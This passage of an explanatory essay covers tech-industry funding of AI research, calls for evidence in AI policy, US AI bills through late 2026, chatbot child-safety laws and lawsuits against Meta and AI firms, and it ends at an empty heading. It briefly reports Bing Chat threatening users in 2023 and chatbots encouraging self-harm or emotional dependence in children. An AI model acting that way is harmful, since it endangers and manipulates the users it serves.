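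Researchers also have to decide how strong a result must be to count. The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this large if there were no effect. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta's own researchers accepted p-values of up to 0.1 in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. The election studies, which looked for harm, used a stricter method that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. One of them found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers reported no significant effect, although the result would have counted under the well-being study's standard. The inconsistency may be innocent, since the correction is good practice and academics helped design the election studies, while the well-being study was internal. But someone who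 read only the two conclusions would get a flattering picture of Facebook.

A company can also run many studies and publish only the ones it likes. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell after the platform banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, although the company has presumably tried measures that did.

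Money also affects who gets to speak. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that all but one of the ethics workshops held between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had an organiser who worked for a large technology company or had recently done so. The exception was a workshop on financial services, which featured the heads of AI at four big banks. The paper also describes how Google sponsored and planned a conference to influence policymakers on antitrust, and invited a "token Google critic" for balance.

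### The Grey Hoodie study

The same paper contains the best-known count of technology companies' funding of universities. Mohamed Abdalla, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Toronto, wrote it with his brother Moustafa, of Harvard Medical School. Its title refers to Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry programme that recruited scientists to argue against limits on second-hand smoke.

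The brothers listed all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for money or jobs from any of 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. "Direct funding" meant a grant or award to the professor. "Any tie" also included student fellowships, internships, consulting and past employment. Professors counted as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on it between January 2015 and April 2020.

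Of the 149 professors whose funding the brothers could establish, 77 had received direct funding. Some tie existed for 125 of 148 professors, and for 32 of the 33 who had published on AI ethics. But the brothers could not classify well over a third of the professors. The last column below shows the range in which the true share could fall, from none of the unclassified professors having a tie to all of them having one.

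| Group | Kind of tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | Direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| All computer science (267) | Any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| Works on AI (135) | Direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Works on AI (135) | Any tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56–93% |
| Published on AI ethics (49) | Direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
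| Published on AI ethics (49) | Any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

People who repeat these figures tend to leave out the unknowns. For example, Hiscott (2025) wrote in *Smokescreen* that 97% of ethics faculty at a handful of prestigious universities had worked for Big Tech or taken its money, but the data support any figure from 65% to 98%. Even 65% would mean that ties were common at these universities.

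The significance of a tie is less clear, because a summer internship twenty years ago counts the same as a large current grant. Mohamed Abdalla, who disclosed that he had himself interned at Google, would have counted as having a tie. The figures for direct funding also don't suggest that companies singled out ethicists, since the rate was 58% both among professors who had published on AI ethics and among AI professors generally.

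Abdalla and Abdalla said they could not prove that technology companies intended to influence academia, because the tobacco companies' motives came out only through lawsuits and no comparable archive of documents exists for Big Tech. Their closest evidence was a Reuters report on leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers. They warned that the four elite universities they studied do not represent all of academia. They also granted that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

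The brothers acknowledged that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because early readers could not see how a grant might sway them and trusted peer review to catch any bias. That may have been a good way to teach, but it is a reason to judge the numbers separately from the analogy.

The paper divided computer scientists. It criticises one conference, FAccT, for taking sponsorship from Google every year. Mohamed Abdalla told The Register, in *Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar* (2021), that every FAccT reviewer had given the paper the lowest possible score. Two of the three reviewers at the conference that published it gave it the highest. Apart from their supervisors, the only professor who had written to support Abdalla and his co-author was Max Tegmark. Google replied that it had made more than 6,500 grants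 in 15 years and that its programmes gave academics unrestricted funding. Unrestricted funding is a good reply to the charge that Google dictates results, but a company that gives it can still choose whom to fund.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The Grey Hoodie data stop in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and describe professors' whole careers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), with two colleagues, studied the funding of individual papers in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias*. They searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences for corporate funders. The share with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of all papers.

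The 10% figure is compatible with the Grey Hoodie study's 52%, because a professor who once won a Google award may publish dozens of papers that Google had no part in. The newer figure is also a minimum, since it misses unacknowledged funding. It leaves out NeurIPS, which the database did not cover, and its data end in 2022. About 12% of the industry-funded papers reached a high citation rate, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. This does not show that money bought the citations, since companies may pick good researchers and give them better equipment.

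Neither count is much help in judging the research legislators most need, which is on how the products affect people. The best recent evidence about that kind of research concerns social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It checked whether any author had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's disclosure period (three to five years). It found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have learned of it from the paper itself for only 20%. Of 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties.

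Ties were also unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This matches the example of the twenty academics, and it would suit a company that wanted to shift blame onto its users. The same pattern would also appear if companies were just more willing to share data about users than about their algorithms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot prove that funding redirected anyone's research. They also define ties broadly, so co-writing a paper with a Google employee counts even if the paper is about Twitter. But when they compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor, so the true number of ties is probably higher.

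Industry research does well on some measures of quality. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) compared how thoroughly papers at five AI conferences documented what other scientists would need to repeat the work. Academic papers did better until 2017, and papers with industry authors have done better since 2018. This counts in the companies' favour, but it covers only the papers they chose to publish, and a company can document one study thoroughly while withholding others.

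Some researchers have begun to disclose more. A checklist filled in for *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers funding, shares, past jobs, relatives who work for AI companies, and free computing time or access to models. Authors must answer whether or not they think a tie affected their work. One author reported that a Swiss public grant had paid for about $70 of access to the models. This is much closer to what medical journals expect than anything in the 2020 data. But a checklist depends on authors answering truthfully, and in social media research many authors did not know or did not care that they had something to declare.

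### Results that companies keep back

Grants affect what outsiders study. Companies have more direct control over their own staff, and here there are specific complaints about AI firms.

The most relevant case concerns OpenAI's research on jobs and the economy. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on AI's possible economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two people leaving its economic research team. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces part of the article, which relied on four anonymous sources. One of those who left was Tom Cunningham, in September 2025. The sources said he described in a parting message a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED, and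 Gizmodo reported that he had joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

OpenAI responded that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's summary of the same article. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take "agency for outcomes". An executive can reasonably take that position, but it is hard to reconcile with independent research, because an economist who expects large job losses may have no remedy to offer.

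If accurate, the account describes selective publication. It does not identify any specific finding that OpenAI suppressed, such as an estimate of lost jobs that executives contradicted in public. The Exxon case rests on documents that record such findings. Fortune (2024) had earlier reported that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team, which included the economic researchers, as the team's head, Miles Brundage, left.

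Other companies have faced similar complaints. Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say Google fired her, while the company has described her departure as a resignation. In 2025, four Meta employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on children using its virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. If the employees are right, the lawyers' advice went further than burying a result, because it discouraged researchers from creating evidence that a court could later obtain.

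Microsoft's case is milder. In February 2023 it released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes became hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Nobody was harmed, and Microsoft had no duty to explain what happened. But other developers could have learned from such a report, and it is the kind of evidence legislators want when they ask for evidence about AI risk.

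### Asking for more evidence

In September 2024 California was deciding whether to adopt SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models. That month seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if legislators want "highly committal" policy, the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because otherwise a major law might do more harm than good. They recommended studying marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

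Casper and colleagues replied that a demand for evidence can make evidence harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose about their own systems. Researchers study what they can measure in a laboratory, so they catch a chatbot's open slurs more easily than its subtler prejudices. A good safety record is also weak evidence about the risk of a disaster that has not happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and those successes made it easier for engineers to discount the warnings.

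To show how familiar the request sounds, they printed three quotations with the subjects blacked out and invited readers to guess which industry each was about. In 1965, a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about smoking wanted "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In a 2024 letter to Newsom against SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks" and worried about American competitiveness. Fred Singer, one of the physicists in *Merchants of Doubt*, wrote in 1990 that the science on climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

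The quotations are hard to tell apart, so a legislator cannot judge a call for more evidence by its wording. The test does not show what Lofgren's motives were. Casper and colleagues chose the passages because they matched, and they warn against drawing conclusions from quotations out of context. An honest sceptic would use much the same words. Candice Odgers, for example, was reporting her own data when she told NPR that technology use had almost no link with teenagers' distress.

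The three cases differ in how much was known at the time. The doctor testified a year after the Surgeon General's report, when scientists had reached a consensus on smoking. In 1990 Exxon's scientists and independent ones already agreed that the planet would warm, though nobody could yet clearly detect the warming. Singer's uncertainty was partly real, but he used it to argue against acting on a forecast that most of his better-qualified colleagues accepted. Lofgren and her co-signers wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. That was true in 2024, but it was a weak guide to the future, since by the following summer Anthropic and OpenAI had both raised their estimates of the risk that their models could help someone make a biological weapon.

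Naomi Oreskes, who co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, discussed AI in March 2025 on *Your Undivided Attention*, a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design. The subtitle of the episode, "Weaponizing Uncertainty", describes tech as "recycling Big Tobacco's playbook". Its summary makes the more careful claim that, as AI spreads, people need to learn to tell genuine scientific uncertainty from manufactured doubt. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale had drawn the parallel with tobacco in 2021. He told The Register that tobacco companies used to ask who really knew whether smoking caused cancer, and that many academics now said the same about the harms of online platforms, as a reason for more funding and study. Some of those academics were right that nobody knew, for example, whether Instagram harmed teenagers.

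Casper and colleagues complained more specifically that five of the seventeen academics had ties to for-profit companies that the statement did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks, Together AI and World Labs. Omitting these ties was a lapse in a document meant to influence legislation, though it does not make the argument wrong. In October 2024 the academics added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. Casper and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that the conflicts were still undisclosed. Bommasani and many of the same people listed their company positions that July, but in a separate article.

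In the statement, Bommasani and colleagues also asked for more than their critics sometimes acknowledge. They favoured more transparency from AI companies, tests for dangerous abilities before release, and a system for reporting harms afterwards. They suggested a registry of capable models. By 2025 they were asking governments to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith, and to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices.

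Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued on the firm's website that governments should leave existing regulation alone until they understand AI's marginal risks. He cited the academics' statement to support his point that those risks were still hypothetical. The academics had said that scientific understanding was "quite limited", but they saw this as a reason to start collecting information. An investor can benefit from a careful statement by scientists in this way even if nobody paid for it.

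Casper and colleagues propose to settle the matter by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what a company may build or sell, from process regulation, which covers how it works and what it must document. In food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process regulation quickly, because documents and outside tests produce the missing evidence. If a government required companies to register any model above a certain cost, for example, the worst result would be some unnecessary paperwork.

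They answer the objection that such rules would be a burden by pointing out that the leading companies have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. This is convincing for registration, which is cheap, but less so for independent risk assessments, which cost more and take time, especially for a small developer. They have a better answer to the objection that the rules would lead to stricter ones later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

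Arvind Narayanan, who signed the 2024 statement, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from AGI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. They conclude that governments should not commit to policies based on such estimates. This is a good argument against treating an executive's estimate of 10% as a measurement. It is weaker against rules based on what a model can do today, because a laboratory can test, for example, whether the model helps a novice with the steps of making a pathogen.

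*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, recommended that legislators use modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as harm that has already occurred. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, had gone further after he broke with the company, writing that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, since a regulator who bans something on a hunch can also do harm.

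Bommasani and colleagues themselves proposed a "blueprint" that would match particular findings, such as a dangerous ability in a model or a demonstrated harm, to particular policies before anyone knows whether the findings will occur. Such a plan offers a practical way to find out whether someone who asks for more evidence would ever act on it. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed out that the blueprint closely resembles an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability. A cigarette maker in 1954 would have had trouble making such a commitment, because its strategy depended on never accepting any finding as sufficient. But the 2024 statement left the blueprint for later, and Casper and colleagues complained that its milestones were too vague for anyone to say when they had been met.

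## Legislators' promises not to repeat the mistakes of social media

Legislators who compare AI companies to social media companies often blame themselves too. Since 2023, members of Congress have said that they let social media grow without proper rules, that this harmed children, and that they will do better with AI. They agree that Congress made a mistake but disagree about what it was, and each account of the mistake calls for a different law.

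### The hearing of May 16, 2023

Six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and critic of the AI industry. The chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who two years earlier had accused Facebook of copying Big Tobacco. He opened by playing a recording of an AI clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI before the threats became real (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, official transcript, 2024).

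Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, recalled that the government had shielded online platforms from liability to give a new industry time to establish itself. "I don't want to repeat that mistake again," he said. Chris Coons thought the mistake was acting too late. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked about AI systems that would learn what holds each person's attention. Alex Padilla brought up social media companies' neglect of languages other than English, and Cory Booker worried that a few firms would control AI as they already controlled much else online. But most of the bills that followed deal with immunity, delay or attention.

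Altman agreed with nearly everyone. When Durbin said he wasn't happy with how online platforms had turned out, Altman replied, "Me, either." He asked for safety tests, independent audits and a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models. Durbin said he could not recall another time when large companies had pleaded with Congress to regulate them.

Altman resisted the comparison once, telling Amy Klobuchar that it was tempting to think of AI in terms of social media, "but this is not social media". He said that a person uses ChatGPT alone, and that what it writes spreads only if that person posts it somewhere. This is a fair distinction for election rumours, which Klobuchar was discussing. It doesn't address the harm a chatbot can do to a teenager who talks to it for hours, since that harm doesn't depend on anything spreading.

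### Immunity from lawsuits

Lindsey Graham used an example to explain the trouble with Section 230. A mother tells a company three times that children are using its app to bully her child. The company's terms promise to prevent bullying, but it never answers. The child kills herself, and Section 230 prevents the mother from suing. When Graham asked, the witnesses agreed that nobody wanted to do that again. Altman added that OpenAI was not claiming the law's protection.

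Marcus pointed out that generating content differs fundamentally from reproducing it. A social network can say that somebody else wrote a cruel message, but a chatbot's maker has no other author to blame, except perhaps the user who typed the question. Social networks were granted immunity because no company can check everything its users post, and that reason is therefore much weaker for chatbots. But Marcus warned that nobody yet knew whether Section 230 applied to chatbots.

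Hawley wanted to go further and give anyone harmed by generative AI a federal right to go to court. He said that agencies usually end up serving the industries they regulate, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus thought this would be too slow because litigation can take a decade or more, but Hawley questioned whether it would be slower than Congress.

That summer Hawley and Blumenthal were promoting a short bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Crowell's *The Future is Here* (2023) describes. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent in December 2023, Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Congress has not given AI companies a new immunity, so in a sense it has kept this promise. But it did so by doing nothing, and it left the courts to decide whether the old immunity covers chatbots. (Some later bills would make developers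 liable outright.)

### Acting too late

At a second hearing, in July 2023, Blumenthal described the mistake on social media differently, saying it was "to delay and disregard the danger", according to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, from his office. By September he was confident that Congress would act. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," his office quotes him as saying. "The only question is how soon and what?"

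Three years later, Congress had still not passed a safety law for frontier AI. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) repeated the promise almost unchanged. "We failed on social media (and still are)," the California senator wrote on September 13, 2026. "We cannot fail here." In 2023, Durbin had given one reason for the delay when he said that the founders designed the Senate to slow things down.

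The companies had also changed their message. On May 8, 2025, Altman and executives from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the computing firm CoreWeave urged senators to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). A critic could conclude that Altman had never meant his request for a licensing agency. But he had also warned in 2023 that rules might slow American companies and let China get ahead, and by 2025 a new administration and Congress cared much more about that. Nobody has produced internal documents that would show which explanation is right.

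### The fight over state laws

States passed their own laws because Congress did not act, and companies then asked Congress to override or block those laws, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said companies could not obey fifty different sets of rules.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, used the history of social media to argue against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. She had complained at the 2023 hearing that Congress had never set national rules for online privacy, and she had written the Kids Online Safety Act with Blumenthal. The Senate passed that bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it that year. In June 2025 she negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz, with exceptions for laws that protect children. She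 then abandoned it, saying that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis against. The margin makes opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was, since Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Still, Blackburn's argument was a good one, because a promise of federal rules for AI would have been easier to believe if federal rules for social media had arrived on time.

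Late in 2025, supporters of preemption tried again and failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a federal law to override them. The order exempted child-safety laws from that request, so social media's history had at least made those laws politically difficult to override.

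In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her, according to LawAI. Their June 2026 draft would have blocked state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. On July 23 they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists requirements including risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers. Scott Peters, a supporter, said the bill's uniform standards were better than a "fifty-state patchwork", according to Obernolte's office.

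The advocacy group ARI saw a serious flaw in the bill's timing, because it would have overridden state laws immediately while relying on a market of private auditors that would take years to set up. The bill had also dropped the three-year limit on the override, leaving it with no end date. ARI feared that the override was drafted so loosely that it might reach state laws that protect patients and consumers as well as those about catastrophes. Companies would have spent several years under neither state nor federal rules, which is close to what senators said they regretted about social media.

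### The bills pending in December 2026

Alarm about AI and the number of proposals both grew in September 2026. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Senate negotiators had discussed requiring companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. IBM's Montgomery had recommended a similar standard of reasonable care in 2023. The Senate draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

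Hawley and Blumenthal, still working together, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy had asked the witnesses in 2023 to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it anyway. Now he was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch". But senators said that neither his bill, nor Hawley's, nor Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence was moving (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

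*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for frontier AI as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What sets it apart | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations check models; no binding federal safety standards | Not law; Obernolte has not formally joined the new version |
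| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Not law; no Republican backer |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside companies; the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer, Maloy |

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues rightly call this a remarkable shift, since the first version of the FRONTIER Act, five months earlier, would have overridden them. The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to the licences that Altman and Graham discussed in 2023.

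Durbin said in 2023 that child abuse on social media had gone almost two decades without Congress's attention. By comparison, detailed AI bills have come early, four years after ChatGPT's release. But AI has changed much faster than social media did, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem. The sponsors also have little time left, because any bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats will control.

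### Products that hold attention

At the 2023 hearing, Hawley described a "war for attention" among online platforms, which earn money from clicks, and asked whether AI would make it worse. Altman said that it might at other companies, but that OpenAI had no advertising business and was so short of chips that it would rather people used ChatGPT less. Jon Ossoff, not satisfied, said that companies whose revenue depends on screen time repeatedly design their products to keep everyone, including children, using them. He advised Altman to address the problem early.

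Altman's answer depended on conditions that could change. When Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever sell advertising, Altman said, "I wouldn't say never," though he preferred subscriptions. Early in 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States. This removed the main reason Altman had given the senators for thinking that OpenAI wouldn't design ChatGPT to be hard to put down, though it doesn't prove that the company now does so. Even subscriptions give a company some reason to keep people attached, since a customer who loses interest will cancel.

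States have moved faster than Congress to regulate chatbots. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law covers companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Their operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from users they know are minors. At least every three hours, the chatbot must remind those minors that they are not talking to a person and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

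Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, at the same time. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers. He feared it would amount to banning chatbots for minors. The break reminder in SB 243 is easy to enforce, but users can easily ignore it. AB 1064 addressed the dangers more directly, but companies would have struggled to prove that their chatbots complied.

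Several federal bills also deal with how chatbots behave towards children. On June 23, 2026, Schiff and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would require design guardrails and parental settings (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). Curtis worried, among other things, that chatbots were "fostering unhealthy emotional dependence" (Office of Senator John Curtis, *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*). A month later, Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed banning chatbots from encouraging self-harm or conducting romances with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). A court could recognise a romance with a child from the messages, but "unhealthy dependence" is much harder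 to define, and legislators never settled what it means for social media either.

### Lobbying and election money

Near the end of the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal said that industries often tell Congress they are "all in favor of rules, but not those rules", and then turn out to dislike every rule. He thought the AI companies were different. The record since then is mixed. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) found that technology companies were helping to draft state chatbot bills while trying to exempt some of their key products. Whether a product is covered depends largely on how the bill defines a chatbot. Some exemptions are sensible, such as the one in California's law for bots that only handle customer service. But a company that helps write the definition can publicly support a safety law that barely applies to its own products.

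The companies have also spent more on politics. OpenAI's reported federal lobbying costs rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. The sums for elections are far larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill. Early in 2026 Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. Anthropic gave a smaller sum, $20 million, to a group that favours regulation. Hashim and colleagues expect spending in 2028 to far exceed that in the 2026 midterm elections.

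University of Edinburgh researchers compared AI companies' lobbying methods with those of tobacco and oil companies, but did not compare their budgets. The amounts donated do not by themselves show what the donors privately believe.

### The opposite lesson

Some legislators and analysts think Congress got the early internet right. At the 2025 hearing, Cruz cited the light rules of the 1990s as the model for AI. Graham, though angry about Section 230, acknowledged that it was meant to let the internet flourish. Under those rules, a small website could host strangers' comments without having a lawyer read each one, and many of the world's largest internet companies developed in the United States.

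It is hard to say how much the rules contributed to that growth, because American companies also had more investment money and a huge market with one language. Much of the argument also concerns protection for other people's posts, which matters less to a company whose own model writes the text. The argument about company size is stronger. Altman told Peter Welch in 2023 that OpenAI could bear a regulatory burden that a smaller company couldn't, and Marcus warned that heavy rules might keep out small competitors while achieving little. A badly designed licence could leave AI in the hands of a few companies, which is something senators also disliked about social media.

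*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) draws a different lesson from social media. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include technology companies, published it in August 2026, after legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose argues that many of these bills copy measures that did not work for social media, such as age checks, content restrictions and bans. She warns against a moral panic and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. A measure that failed for one product does need a better justification before legislators apply it to another. But that supports writing better rules more than it supports waiting, and the Kim and Husted bill is close to the targeted kind she recommends.

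### Did social media harm teenagers?

Legislators who promise not to repeat the mistakes of social media assume that it did serious harm. Researchers still disagree about whether it did, and Facebook's leaked surveys did not settle the question.

Some of the better evidence of harm comes from comparisons over time. In 2025, Jason Nagata and colleagues reported on almost 12,000 American children whom researchers had followed for three years from the age of nine or ten. When children used social media more than they usually did, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later. Higher symptoms did not predict more use, which counts against the idea that unhappy children simply go online more. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used Facebook's arrival at American colleges on different dates between 2004 and 2006 as a natural experiment, and found that students'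 mental health got worse after it arrived.

University of Manchester researchers followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier social media use led to more anxiety or depression a year later. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in December 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. The committee also described ways particular features could hurt some children, and it did not conclude that social media was safe.

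The most direct way to test whether social media harms people is to pay them to stop using it. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with about 35,000 users of Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US election. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's reported mood by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person in the middle of a group of 100 up about two places. However, the participants were adults, and the experiment was one of the election studies that needed Meta's approval. It also couldn't show what happens when a teenager's whole class leaves at once, the change that psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt most want.

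These results conflict less than the headlines about them. Social media could have a small average effect on teenagers and still severely harm a minority, especially if others benefit. But the small average effect found so far is inconsistent with the claim that social media has damaged a whole generation. Legislators also cannot use these studies to determine what chatbots do to children, because a chatbot replies to the child, remembers earlier conversations and can pose as a friend.

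The dispute matters most for laws about attention, because limits on a product's design affect every user, including those the product helps. It matters much less for immunity, because the mother in Graham's example would have to show what happened to her own child, whatever the average for all children. Juries reached verdicts against Meta in 2026 while researchers were still arguing about that average.

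## Lawsuits: from cigarettes to social media to chatbots

Lawyers suing Meta on behalf of individual users only had to persuade a jury that the company had more likely than not harmed their own client, and in 2026 they began to win. State governments and private lawyers are now using the same approach against AI companies.

### How the legal strategy works

Suppose the parents of a thirteen-year-old girl with an eating disorder sue the maker of a photo app. To get around Section 230, their lawyer argues that the app is a product and that features the company built, such as an endless feed, midnight alerts and a filter that narrows her face, are design defects. The lawyer also adds a claim for failure to warn.

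The company will ask the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge refuses, discovery goes ahead, and the company has to hand over its research and its staff's messages. A memo in which an engineer warns about the midnight alerts helps the parents show that the company knew of the danger, and it may persuade the jury to add punitive damages, which punish bad conduct, to the compensation for the harm. Once a lawyer has read the memo out at trial, other families can use it too. Courts that face thousands of similar claims usually try a few first, called bellwethers, so that both sides can estimate what the rest are worth.

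States have a further advantage because consumer protection laws forbid companies to deceive the public. A state attorney general can win by proving the deception, without proving that the app made any particular girl ill. The penalties can add up. Florida, for example, wants up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion. A state can also sue a company for creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to the health or safety of the whole community, and ask for money to repair it.

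### The verdicts against Meta

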